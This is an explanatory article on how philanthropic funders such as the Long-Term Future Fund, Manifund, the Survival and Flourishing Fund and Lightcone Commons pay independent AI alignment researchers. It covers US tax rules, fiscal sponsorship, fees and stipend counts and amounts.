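# Philanthropic funding of independent AI alignment researchers

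## What an independent alignment researcher is and how the practice began

An independent alignment researcher studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, without an employer or an academic post. Some work full time and some part time, and most live on charitable grants. Since about 2018, a few funders have paid these researchers directly. Nearly all of these funders are close to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where a donation or a career does the most good. They usually pay a stipend, a grant that covers living costs for a stated period of work.

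John Wentworth described the job at its most comfortable in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), posted that November on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this research first appears. He was 29, self-employed, on course to make about $90,000 that year, and working on his own research agenda. A grant application took him about a day to write, and he typically got a decision in about a month. He had quit a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant in late 2019. That date fits a $30,000 grant that Oliver Habryka (2019) reported in November 2019 on behalf of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which takes open applications and makes small grants, many of them to individuals. Wentworth was writing to recruit people, and the arrangement had worked for him. His income shows what a well-regarded grantee could earn in 2021, but it is weak evidence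 of what grantees typically earned.

Wentworth used "independent" to mean self-employed, with everything that entails, and also, more broadly, having no standard agenda to follow and so having to work out one's own. He excluded people mentored by an established researcher and people working for an alignment organization. Some of them are technically self-employed too, but someone else has worked out part of the agenda for them.

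The word "alignment" is less clearly defined. Paul Christiano (2017), in *Funding for alignment research*, took it to mean building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests", which is broader than building systems that do what a designer or user intends. He limited his own funding to work that would advance alignment more than it advanced AI in general, and that addressed the risk of AI doing irreversible damage to society's course.

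The practical side of the job depends more on the research method. Conceptual research relies mainly on reasoning and mathematics, with little or no experimentation on AI models. Wentworth's 2019 project, for example, was a theory of abstraction for "embedded" agents, which are part of the world they reason about. Empirical researchers run experiments on trained models, so they need computing power and access to the models.

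### Four cases that grant lists mix together

Funders publish lists of their grants, often called payout reports, which group together at least four kinds of recipient. The money pays for something different in each case.

Self-directed researchers choose their own questions, and the grant pays for research. The LTFF's *April 2019* payout report (2019) listed $30,000 each for three such researchers. Nikhil Kunapuli, who had come from an AI hardware startup, wanted to understand robustness in AI using theoretical biology, where most mutations kill neither the organism nor the ecosystem. Anand Srinivasan, who had come from a software company, hoped to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent internally, starting from its architecture and training. David Girardo was using type theory, category theory and neuroscience to look for the basic elements from which a mind builds layered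 abstractions.

An upskilling grant, as people in the field call it, pays for someone to study so that they can do research later. Orpheus Lummis got $10,000 in the same round to work through textbooks, write well-known reinforcement learning algorithms from scratch and read the alignment literature before starting a PhD. Habryka reported that Vojtěch Kovařík, who had done research in mathematics and game theory, got $43,000 in November 2019 for a year of visits to research organizations. A grant like this may still have worked if the person publishes nothing during it, because the test is whether they do useful alignment research afterwards.

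Some grantees are students who receive top-up grants. Alex Turner, a third-year PhD student in computer science who supported himself as a teaching assistant, asked the LTFF for one or more trimesters of funding so that he could work on alignment instead. He received $30,000. In the *August 2019* round (2019), the fund gave Sören Mindermann $36,982 toward a PhD. Students like these already have a university and a supervisor, and are working toward a degree. The grant changes how they spend their time, so the thesis is probably not entirely a result of the grant.

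The founder of a small group that has not yet incorporated may appear on a grant list as an individual while planning to employ others. For example, Ozzie Gooen, whose project was in forecasting rather than alignment proper, received $20,000 from the LTFF in November 2018 to set up a forecasting community, then $70,000 in April 2019, which he wanted for hiring a software engineer. The Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled copy of the fund's grant records that nobody seems to have checked line by line, lists a larger grant of $234,000 in January 2022 to try out a new organization in London. Groups that are not legal entities often work under a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers their money.

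Some people fit more than one of these cases. Joe Collman's $10,000 grant of November 2019 was for a solo project, guided by the academic David Krueger, to learn the field and investigate a proposed safety method in which AI systems debate each other. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Some advice on independent research* (2022), wrote that he had done independent research beside his PhD for about a year and would now pause the PhD for six months to do it full time. He could be classed as a student or an independent researcher depending on the month. Such overlaps make independent researchers hard to count, since a total that includes all four cases will be much larger than one that includes only people who make their living from their own research agenda.

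### Why people worked outside institutions

The simplest explanation is that there were few jobs. Habryka wrote in the April 2019 report that "only in recent years" had there been routes into alignment that also offered funding, status and a stable social life. He was praising the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that had worked on the problem for much longer. This is one insider's recollection, not a count of vacancies. However, the LTFF noted in its earlier *November 2018* report (2018) that Ought, a young nonprofit that tried to apply alignment ideas in practice, had more trouble hiring than raising money. The people whom the few employers wanted were presumably scarce too, and a stipend gave someone time to become such a person or to show that they already were one.

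Habryka made a related case for funding Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left AI Impacts, a research group, and wanted to study AI forecasting and strategy. Because salaries in the field were low, people whose jobs did not work out had few savings and soon had to take whatever work paid. He wanted her to have "runway", enough money to do research alone and try out at several organizations before choosing one. He saw independence as a stage between jobs, while Wentworth recommended it as a way of life, and the two ideas have coexisted rather awkwardly in the practice ever since.

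University funding for AI safety mostly reached people who already had a place at a university. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* promised millions of dollars to researchers "in academic and other nonprofit institutions". Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) committed about $1,245,000 over five years to seven PhD students in machine learning, or roughly $36,000 per student per year. The LTFF paid several individuals a similar amount, $30,000, a year later, so the fellowship's five years of security were more of an attraction than the sum. Researchers who had no university place, or whose questions no department recognized, had to look for funding elsewhere. Christiano said he expected the money from his own small scheme to go to topics outside the usual research paradigms of machine learning, or to researchers with unusual backgrounds.

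It also helped that the work was cheap, since a person doing conceptual research needs a desk, an income and readers. *Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research*, a guide written when the language model GPT-3 was new, told beginners that writing a lot was the best way into conceptual work and that they could start by summarizing others' work. The budget for experiments was much larger in Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a later request for technical proposals. The foundation expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months, on anything from credits for running companies' models to seed money for whole research organizations.

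Wentworth went further and argued that independence suited the subject. He thought alignment lacked what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, because researchers didn't agree on what the key problems were or which tools applied. He argued that such a field needs new framings, and that someone not committed to an existing agenda is free to develop them. The argument has some force for 2021, but Wentworth himself quoted an objection from another researcher, Adam Shimi, that most people who try to take a new direction end up taking the same obvious one as everyone else. His remedy was to use knowledge that others in the field lack, which in his case was systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. That is good advice for someone with a broad technical education, but it doesn't much help a recent graduate without one.

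Some supporters of the practice had doubts from the start. Christiano thought many people should follow a more traditional career instead of taking his money, though he did not want to be paternalistic about it. Hobbhahn had enjoyed his own experience but thought results varied a great deal from person to person, and he worried that bad experiences would discourage people.

### The Long-Term Future Fund turns to individuals, 2018–2019

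Christiano's scheme supported independent alignment research before any fund had adopted the practice. In August 2017 he planned to allocate about $120,000 that year, at $10,000 a month for one to twelve months of full-time work. He had already allocated $70,000. An application could be as short as a paragraph, and a nonprofit would pay the researcher as a contractor. He lists three first-round awards, of $20,000, $10,000 and $10,000, probably made in October 2016, though his own dates conflict. He allocated the money using his own judgment and wrote that he was answerable to nobody else.

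At that time the LTFF was part of EA Funds, a set of pooled donation funds that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran, and a single manager, Nick Beckstead, decided its grants. In July 2018 a forum post, *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018), complained that Beckstead's two funds had gone months without a grant or a public update. In the next payout, in August, Beckstead divided the LTFF's money among four organizations: MIRI, CEA itself, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning (Beckstead, 2018, *July 2018*). The grants totaled about $917,000, more than half of it to MIRI.

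Beckstead suggested that the organizations spend the money on saving their employees' time, for instance on better electronics or childcare, because lack of funds held back their work much less than it used to. He left university-based grantees off his list because he thought university rules would stop them from spending it that way. He did not conclude that the next dollar should go to people with no salary, though someone else might from the same reasoning.

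In autumn 2018 CEA replaced him with a team chaired by Matt Fallshaw, with Helen Toner, Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as members. CEA argued in *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* (2018) that several managers could put more effort into each grant, publish fuller reasons, and reach further into the community through their personal networks. When a commenter pointed out that people had foreseen the old structure's problems long before, CEA acknowledged that feedback from donors and the community had largely inspired the change. The announcement did not promise to fund individuals, but a team that looks for grants through its personal networks will meet many of them.

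In a small, hurried first round in November 2018, the new managers gave about $95,500 in five grants: a summer school on AI safety, Gooen's forecasting community, an informal conference alongside a large machine learning meeting, and $50,000 split between MIRI and Ought. No independent alignment researcher got a stipend. But more than 50 smaller projects had applied, and the managers would have been interested in giving them about $250,000.

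Any fund with open applications has to decide how highly a proposal must be rated to receive money. Grantmakers call this threshold the funding bar, and it falls when money is plentiful and rises when it is short. In November 2018, the managers had about $120,000 but left some $24,500 of it unspent because they lacked the time to evaluate applications they thought promising.

The Long-Term Future Fund first gave stipends for alignment research in its April 2019 round. It received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 after the first deadline, and its managers reopened applications for two weeks. They initially recommended 23 grants worth $923,150, in the forum post *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019). The fund did not make two of these grants, one of them because it did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and private donors paid for both. The final list had 21 grants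 worth $875,150.

| | August 2018 | November 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | One manager | Team of five | Team of five |
| Grants | 4 | 5 | 21 |
| Total | About $917,000 | About $95,500 | $875,150 |
| Share to MIRI, CFAR, Ought and other established organizations | All | About 52% | About 29% |
| Stipends for self-directed alignment researchers | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The managers had guessed in November that 40 percent for smaller projects and 60 percent for established organizations might be about right, but by April the smaller projects had about 71 percent. Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, a later attempt to find out what came of these grants, described the fund as having become "a different, more active beast", with more grants, more speculative ones, and more informative reasons for them.

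Most of the 18 people on the April round's list were doing something other than alignment research, such as running a forecasting platform, organizing a biosecurity meeting or making videos. Five had grants that were plainly for doing or learning technical alignment research: Kunapuli, Srinivasan, Girardo, Turner and Lummis. Together they received $130,000, about 15 percent of the round's total.

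In October 2019, Habryka answered the forum question *What funding sources exist for technical AI safety research*, writing that he thought the LTFF was the most active funder of independent researchers. He also named Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy individual with a budget for people doing interesting research, some small private donors, and MIRI, which had paid a few independent researchers in the past. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn mainly finances, was then open only to applicants with some institutional affiliation.

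In 2026 the LTFF still takes applications year-round. Manifund, a web platform, practises regranting, in which chosen people, called regrantors, each get a budget to hand out as grants on their own judgment. The AI Alignment Foundation offers independent researchers grants and fiscal sponsorship, and prefers approaches it considers neglected.

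## How money gets from a donor to a person

A donor can send money directly to an alignment researcher, but the gift isn't tax-deductible, and most donors don't know whom to pay. Larger donors have often already moved their money into a foundation or a charitable account, and US tax law limits whom these can pay directly. So the money usually passes through at least one charity, which takes legal responsibility for it, and someone other than the donor usually chooses the researcher.

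### What US tax law allows

A private foundation typically gets its money from one person, family or company. In the Tax Reform Act of 1969, Congress restricted such foundations' grants to individuals, partly because the Ford Foundation had given travel and study grants to former aides of Robert Kennedy after his assassination. Under section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code, a foundation owes a 20 percent tax on grants to individuals for "travel, study, or other similar purposes" unless it meets two conditions. It must choose recipients objectively, under a procedure that the Internal Revenue Service has approved in advance. The grant must also be a scholarship or fellowship at an educational institution, a prize, or money for a specific purpose such as producing a report or improving a scientific skill. A stipend for alignment research would normally count as money for a specific purpose.

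The IRS approves a foundation's procedure for choosing grantees once, not each grant, so a foundation that funds many people can manage the paperwork. A foundation that wants to support two or three researchers usually finds it easier to give to a public charity, which draws on a wider range of donors and is not subject to section 4945. The charity must then choose the researchers itself.

Instead of a foundation, many donors use a donor-advised fund (DAF), which is an account at a charity, often the charitable arm of an investment firm such as Fidelity or Schwab. Stanford University's *Donor Advised Funds (DAFs)* explains that donors get their tax deduction when they pay into the account. After that, they can only recommend grants, which the charity can approve or refuse. The rule on grants to individuals is stricter for DAFs than for foundations. Section 4966 of the tax code, which Congress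 added in 2006, taxes any payment from a DAF to a "natural person", and the IRS cannot approve a procedure to avoid the tax. A DAF can therefore support a researcher only through an organization.

For someone without an employer, that organization is usually a fiscal sponsor. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), a sponsor handles a project's money, makes sure the project uses it properly, and may also do the bookkeeping, payroll and tax filings. One common arrangement is called "Model C". MAPS (2024), a charity for psychedelic research that sponsors projects in its own field, describes it as a relationship between a grantmaker and a grantee. The sponsor approves the project, collects donations for it in a separate fund, then grants the money to whoever runs it.

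Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors stresses that the sponsor keeps legal control and that the project has to follow the sponsor's policies. This oversight gives sponsors a reason to charge a fee. SparkWell, a sponsor close to the effective altruism movement, charges 7 percent, which also covers financial services and a monthly check-in.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's open application

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the obvious place for a researcher who knew no donors to apply, because applicants needed no introduction. The fund's managers, most of whom spent most of their time on other work in the field, decided which applications to fund. The fund's report on the sixteen months from January 2022, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gave a median response time of 29 days.

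In 2023 EA Funds was a fiscally sponsored project of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in the UK and the US, so a donation to the LTFF was legally a donation to one of those charities. EA Funds then left Effective Ventures and, on July 1, 2025, merged with CEA, which had run it in 2018. The organization hosting the fund bore the legal risk of every grant and could overturn the managers' decisions after its own checks, as happened with one of the April 2019 grants.

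The fund also depended on a few large donors. Jaan Tallinn gave it $675,000 in one of his 2021 gifts through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The LTFF received two large grants at the end of that year. In EA Funds' *December 2021* report, its chair guessed that small donations would not be enough and that the fund would rely mainly on larger funders from then on. Open Philanthropy provided about 45 percent of the LTFF's money in 2022. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, also worked for Open Philanthropy at the time. A researcher who applied to both got two separate decisions, but the decisions were not fully independent of each other.

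In 2023 the LTFF tried to become less dependent on Open Philanthropy. Bergal announced that she would step down as chair, and Open Philanthropy agreed to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors over six months, up to $3.5 million. The fund had $992,870 left on July 3, about as much as it had spent each month that spring. Bergal and colleagues reported that the managers put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40 percent of the grants that had cleared the funding bar. Because the fund's donors had less to give, some applicants who cleared the bar still could not count on a stipend.

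The LTFF, a fund known for paying individuals, was still taking applications in 2026, but that summer its managers announced that they would close it. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the departing head of the fund wrote that he and his colleagues had other work they considered more valuable, and that many other grantmakers had entered the field since 2017. He also cited legal friction. Some of the grants he was keenest on, including grants to individuals, took a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for CEA, and he found himself adjusting what he would consider to what CEA could handle. He thought CEA's position was reasonable.

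The managers planned to direct about $2.8 million of the remaining balance to existing applicants and similar projects, and to transfer about $0.9 million to a successor within EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and accepts applications from individuals at any time. EA Funds expects the new fund's grants to typically be below $150,000 and promises a first public report before the end of 2026, but has not yet committed to a response time. It tells donors that AI safety already has plenty of ways to find and train people but too few organizations for them to work in. Researchers who only want to work alone can apply, but the new fund was not mainly meant for them.

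Giving What We Can, a charity that recommends funds to donors, used to give part of its Risks and Resilience Fund to the LTFF. It has declined to endorse the LTFF's successor until it can evaluate the new team, probably in early 2027.

### Manifund and its regrantors

In Manifund's regranting program, a regrantor can approach a researcher and offer a grant, whereas the LTFF waited for applications. Donors give to the program as a whole or to a particular regrantor, and cannot then veto what the regrantor does with the money. For 2025, Manifund gave its regrantors budgets of $100,000 or more each and had them look for grants of roughly $5,000 to $50,000. The regrantors included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn, by then at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Most had full-time jobs in the field and made grants on the side.

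Manifund reviews each grant before paying it. It can fund charities, individuals and, after further checks, for-profit companies, but not political campaigns. It can veto any grant, though it says it will defer strongly to the regrantor. Regrantors may fund their own projects, which Manifund reviews more closely. Manifund publishes the recipient, the amount and the regrantor's reasons on its website, and advises anyone who needs secrecy to go to another funder. The LTFF was more accommodating about privacy, and 52 of the grantees in its 2022–2023 report had asked it not to publish their grants.

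Manifund says that, at its fastest, it gets money into a researcher's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant, but it gives no median. In July 2023, when Joseph Bloom had been working independently for six months, two regrantors gave him $25,000 to continue for another six, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. A month's delay can matter a good deal to someone relying on a six-month grant.

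Manifund wanted at least $2 million for 2026, enough for 10 to 15 regrantors with $100,000 each, and hoped for $5 million. It also added a second kind of regrantor, who brings their own money. Donors with at least $50,000 to give in 2026 can choose the recipients themselves, and Manifund arranges the fiscal sponsorship, grant agreement and payment. It particularly had in mind employees of AI companies. Several had already been regrantors with other people's money, and could now use their own because their shares had risen in value.

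### A $50,000 gift, step by step

Suppose such a donor has $50,000 in a DAF and wants to pay for a researcher's next few months.

1. The donor recommends a $50,000 grant to Manifold for Charity, the registered charity that operates Manifund. The charity that holds the DAF approves the recommendation and sends the money. The donor gets no new tax deduction, having already taken one when the money went into the DAF.
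2. Manifund keeps 5 percent, or $2,500, for its own running costs. The other $47,500 is available for the donor to regrant.
3. The researcher posts a project description on the site, and the donor offers the $47,500 with a written explanation.
4. Manifund checks that it can lawfully support the project, and the researcher signs a grant agreement.
5. Manifund sends the researcher $47,500 by bank transfer.

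The exact sum depends on how Manifund charges. The figures above assume the 5 percent cut of donations described on its home page. In its 2025 announcement, Manifund instead asked large donors for an extra 5 percent. A donor would then pay $52,500 for the researcher to receive $50,000, or could split a fixed $50,000 into a grant of about $47,619 and a contribution of $2,381 to Manifund. A sponsor that took 7 percent out of a $50,000 gift would leave the researcher $46,500.

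Manifund must be free to refuse the donor's recommendation at the fourth step. If it had to pay whomever the donor named, it would only be passing the DAF's money to a person, which section 4966 is meant to prevent. The promise of payment within a week doesn't cover the first step, because the week starts when the donor recommends the researcher. The SFF warns its grantees that checks by the charity holding a DAF can add one to three months.

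Other funders pay their grants through Manifund. In summer 2026, for example, grantmaking.ai, a public directory of AI safety projects seeking money, ran a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. *Open Thread 441* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's widely read blog, advertised the round with a priority deadline of July 13. Applicants did not need a legal entity. The round brought in new money, but its three reviewers, Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, had all been Manifund regrantors.

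Manifund publishes a ledger for the round, which allows a rough check of how quickly it pays. An undated copy lists two deposits totaling $1 million, 18 payments totaling $557,800, and eight pending offers totaling $239,650. It also dates the public recommendation for seven of the paid projects, and each payment followed within four days. One other offer was still pending eight days after its recommendation. These dates are consistent with Manifund's claim, but they only cover payments to a project's account on the platform. The transfer to the researcher's bank comes later.

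Researchers cannot apply to the grant program of FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. FAR.AI takes nominations only from experts with a strong track record because, according to its *Grantmaking* page, it has limited capacity to evaluate proposals. The program has $12 million from Open Philanthropy and is nominally open to independent researchers, but the four grantees listed on the page all work at universities: Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich. Nomination favors people whom established experts already know, though four grantees are too few to prove a bias.

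### Whether an individual can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) requires independent researchers to have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply (SFF, 2026). The SFF recommends grants, but a separate entity pays them, so the recipient must be one that this entity can lawfully support.

Finding a sponsor may not be hard. Liron Shapira, who runs the online show Doom Debates and recommended grants in the SFF's 2026 round, says it took him about an hour to sign up with Manifund as his sponsor. He said this while urging people to apply, and a researcher with a less public record might wait longer. Still, the requirement seems to add little more than a form and a fee, at least for anyone who knows about it in time.

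An application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) goes through two stages. In the first, about 40 people called speculators can make small early grants from budgets of roughly $250,000 each, and most recipients get the money within a month of approval. Over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had such a grant. In the second stage, a smaller group of recommenders directs most of the money, which comes from Jaan Tallinn. For its main 2026 round, the SFF set a deadline of April 22, planned to announce the results in September, and expected to pay out the money by the end of the year. An independent researcher who didn't get an early grant could therefore wait eight months for a first payment. By default, recipients must release what they produce under open licenses.

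The SFF generally used to support charities, while a sister organization called Survival and Flourishing made grants to individuals, according to *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, an older call for applications. Survival and Flourishing was itself a project with a fiscal sponsor, a charity called Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs. Tallinn was later the main donor to Lightspeed Grants, a round open to individuals. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Hack Club Bank acted as fiscal sponsor for successful applicants who needed one, so they didn't have to find their own beforehand.

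### Lightcone Commons

Most of the LTFF's remaining money will go out through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka launched in summer 2026. It uses a version of the SFF's method. Funders rank the evaluators they trust, or the projects themselves, in order of preference. If two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Lightcone Commons adds 5 percent to each grant (2 percent for the evaluator and 3 percent for the platform), so a $50,000 stipend costs the funders $52,500, but it waived this charge for the LTFF.

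Individuals can apply without a sponsor. Staff decide whether the work counts as charitable and, if it does, provide the sponsorship themselves. If it doesn't, the researcher can still get money from funders who don't need their grants to be charitable, and a company owned by the platform can sign the contract. Applications for the first round closed on August 23, 2026. Habryka expected to announce the recommendations around October 23 and to have most grants paid within a month of that. He also wants to give some people budgets for immediate grants. If the next full round approves a project that one of them has already funded, the money first refills that person's budget.

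Habryka expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million of that, on condition that others gave as much, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) has long given away, had offered about $5 million. Money from both men had already reached individuals through the LTFF. Applying through several routes is useful to a researcher because different people judge the applications, but if either donor changed his mind, several of those routes would be affected at once.

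Where a researcher lives can matter as much as who is paying. Lightcone Commons accepts applications from abroad, but Habryka warned that he had found it nearly impossible to send money to Russia or India. A reader in India replied that the country restricts foreign charitable contributions but not payments for services, and asked whether the platform's company could hire him under a research contract instead. Habryka thought that might be a lot easier and said he would look into it.

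## How many people have been funded, for how much and how long

The Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) payout reports are the best source for counting independent alignment researchers. For most grants, they list the recipient's name, the amount and a short description of the work. EA Funds said in 2026, when it announced the fund's successor, that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. These figures include grants to organizations as well as individuals, across every cause the fund supported.

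| Period or report | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 27 | $1.65 million | $61,000 |
| July 2021 | 18 | $0.98 million | $55,000 |
| December 2021 | 34 | About $2.1 million | $61,000 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | $37,000 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | About 141 | About $5.5 million | $39,000 |

The last row is a sum of individual entries. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues itemized 128 grants worth about $4.9 million, a few dated April 2024. They also gave a combined figure of $529,819 for 13 more grantees who did not want their grants reported publicly. The fund made about 20 grants a month in 2022 and early 2023, then about 13 a month in the next period, when it was short of money.

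These five reports cover about 550 grants and $22 million. The remaining third of the fund's grants were made in its first years or after April 2024. EA Funds also has a public database of grants but has been slow to update it. *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants*, by an outsider named Ricardo, used the database as it stood in December 2023. He found very few grants for that year and attributed this mostly to late entries. At that time, the database listed $4.8 million in 2022 grants from another EA Funds fund, which covers global health. After an update, the figure was about $11 million.

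Much of the money went to things other than alignment research. The largest grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report was $250,000 for one student's PhD in computer science. The report also lists $100,000, which the fund expected to get back, for an app to fight pandemics. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) lists $200,000 for a forecasting tournament and $177,000 to set up a nonprofit for AI governance. In December 2021, EA Funds reported $250,000 for an undergraduate degree in biology. The list for 2022 and early 2023 includes a large conference, a science fiction or fantasy novel about effective altruism, and travel to meetings on biological weapons.

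### Counting the research stipends

To separate out the researchers, we count an entry as a research stipend if the money goes to one or more people rather than an organization, the description gives the length of the work in weeks, months or years, and the work is technical or conceptual research on AI safety. This includes interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model) and the theory of agents. Grants that combine research with study count, but grants only for study or a career change don't. Neither do grants for degrees, equipment, events, governance, teaching or outreach.

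Bergal and colleagues' table for January 2022 to April 2023 has about 260 entries, of which 51 meet these conditions. Those 51 total $2.7 million, about a fifth of what the fund paid out in those sixteen months. Zhang and colleagues' table has another 43.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research stipends with a stated length | 51 | 43 |
| Different people named | 46 | 36 |
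| Anonymous entries | 8 | 5 |
| Median grant | $32,000 | About $34,000 |
| Most common length | 6 months (20 grants) | 6 months (17 grants) |
| Grants for a year or longer | 14 | 5 |

The first column covers at most 57 people, counting three unnamed teammates and the eight anonymous grantees. The middle half of its grants were between about $20,000 and $62,000. Six-month grants to one person were typically about $29,000 and ranged from $6,000 to $70,000.

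Grants for a year or more became much rarer in the second period, when 14 of the 43 stipends were for four months. Several of these four-month stipends funded people to continue projects they had begun in MATS, a training program that pairs early-career researchers with alignment mentors. By then, grantees were more likely to be finishing a supervised project than starting their own research agenda.

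The 51 grants exclude 28 entries in the first table that seem to fund the same kind of research but list no duration, such as $50,000 to Charlie Steiner for work on how an AI system could learn human values. Including them raises the count to 79 grants and 66 named people, and lowers the median to $30,000. About 30 other entries paid for study or a change of career. Some entries are hard to classify under any rule. Simon Skade, for example, got $35,625 for three months of independent study, but was also meant to publish progress toward new insights. His grant is excluded here, though someone else might reasonably include it.

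Multiplying each grant's stated length by the number of people on its team gives a total of about 36 years of work in the first table and 20 in the second. If everyone worked full time, that would be about 27 people working continuously through the first period and 20 through the second. Some worked part time, which would lower these figures, but including the grants with no stated length would raise them. Researchers employed by companies or universities are normally counted at one date, so these figures are a fairer comparison than the total number of people the fund ever paid.

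### What a year of work paid

Two people doing similar work for the same length of time could get very different amounts. The table below converts some of the LTFF's grants to yearly rates. The five-person sample is from the 2022–2023 list, and each grant went to one person.

| Researcher | Work | Grant | Length | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Kees Dupuis | Ways to make language models useful for alignment research | $120,000 | 12 months | $120,000 |
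| Garrett Baker | Alignment research | $96,000 | 12 months | $96,000 |
| Jeremy Gillen | Alignment problems in a type of reinforcement learning | $40,000 | 6 months | $80,000 |
| Johannes Mayer | Turning intuitions about goals and abilities into concepts that apply to computer systems | $24,000 | 6 months | $48,000 |
| Iván Godoy | Study and research on the theory of agents | $6,000 | 6 months | $12,000 |

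Across all 51 grants, the median rate was about $60,000 per person per year. Dupuis's rate was ten times Godoy's, though both planned to work full time. Godoy was starting a research group in Buenos Aires, and the fund considered local salaries when setting stipends.

The highest and lowest rates are harder to interpret. The lowest was $7,645 for twelve months, which went to an anonymous researcher to examine assumptions behind existing alignment work. That is too little to live on in most rich countries, so it probably supplemented other income, but the entry has no information about this. The highest was Alex Turner's $220,000 for a year. Vanessa Kosoy's grant of $100,000 for two years makes her appear to have earned $50,000 a year, but it covered only half her stipend, and MIRI paid the other half. Some grants also covered computing, equipment or travel, so those researchers kept less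 than the full rate.

John Wentworth's grants grew severalfold between 2019 and 2024. He received $30,000 in 2019 and $35,000 in early 2021. Later in 2021, a private donor paid him $50,000 for six months on the LTFF's recommendation. The fund awarded him $180,000 for a year in September 2022 and $200,000 for a year in January 2024. He was one of its most highly rated grantees, so his grants are a poor guide to what someone with a first grant could expect.

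Most of the 51 stipends would also fall within the $10,000 to $150,000 range that EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page lists as typical for the LTFF's successor.

### Manifund's grants

By July 2026, 22 Manifund regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The grants went to 201 projects, since several regrantors often contribute to the same one. The average was about $15,000 per grant and $25,000 per project. If each project were one person's work, counting each grant as a person would overstate the number of recipients by about 65%.

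Many of the projects funded through Manifund are organizations. Manifund lists 146 grants from April 2025 to June 2026, worth about $2 million in total. More than half of that money went to eight projects, none of them a stipend for a lone researcher. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, got $365,000 from five regrantors. The others include a feature film, a blogging fellowship and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

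Grants to individuals appear lower down the list and are usually smaller. Joel Becker gave $32,000 for someone's three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering. Marius Hobbhahn twice gave $10,000 for three months of full-time work on Inspect, a software tool. A project called "Fund thebes' model tinkering" received about $21,000 in November 2025, in three grants from two regrantors. Project titles like these don't reliably show how many people are being paid or whether they have another job, so the list can't be sorted by the rule used for the LTFF.

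### What makes the counts wrong

Many researchers received several grants. Six of the 36 people named in the LTFF's second set of stipends were already in the first. Joe Collman's $35,000 in July 2021 was his third grant from the fund. According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund had supported Logan Smith for two years at $40,000 every six months, but the two tables list only three such grants under his name. The same person's grants may also be listed under different names. Maximilian Kaufmann has two grants in the first table, and a third went to Max Kaufmann, presumably the same person.

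Team grants can make a count of funded people too low or too high. Sam Marks's grant paid three people for three weeks, but its entry names only him. Avery Griffin and Lucius Bushnaq each have a May 2023 entry of about $32,000, described as a stipend for two people. Adding up the stated team sizes would count four people when there were almost certainly two.

Some grants for individuals' work went to organizations. AI Safety Support received $50,000 for Jay Bailey to spend six months on an interpretability project. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi received his first grant in his own name, but the next went to a company, Prompt Human. The rule used above excludes both grants to organizations but still counts Feuillade-Montixi because of his first grant.

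Anonymity is a bigger problem for counting people, because an anonymous researcher may also have a named grant elsewhere in the same table. About 70 of the roughly 260 entries for 2022 and early 2023 have no name. The 52 grantees who wanted no public report received $1.41 million in total and don't appear at all. Ricardo's analysis suggests that anonymity affects the LTFF more than EA Funds' other funds, most of which had under 10 percent anonymous grants.

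Not all approved grants were paid. The LTFF recommended $13.0 million in 2022 and early 2023 but paid $12.16 million. Turner's $220,000, the largest of the 51 stipends, was still unpaid when the report came out. Excluding it would lower the total by 8 percent and the median only slightly, to $31,000. In 2021, three applicants withdrew after the fund approved a combined $102,000 for them, and Dan Hendrycks did not take up the $10,000 it had announced for his project.

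A delayed payment can also make one grant look like two. The April 2023 report lists a $98,000 grant to Jeffrey Ladish, to start a cybersecurity and alignment organization, as approved but unpaid. The next report lists $98,000 to his organization, Palisade Research, for the same purpose.

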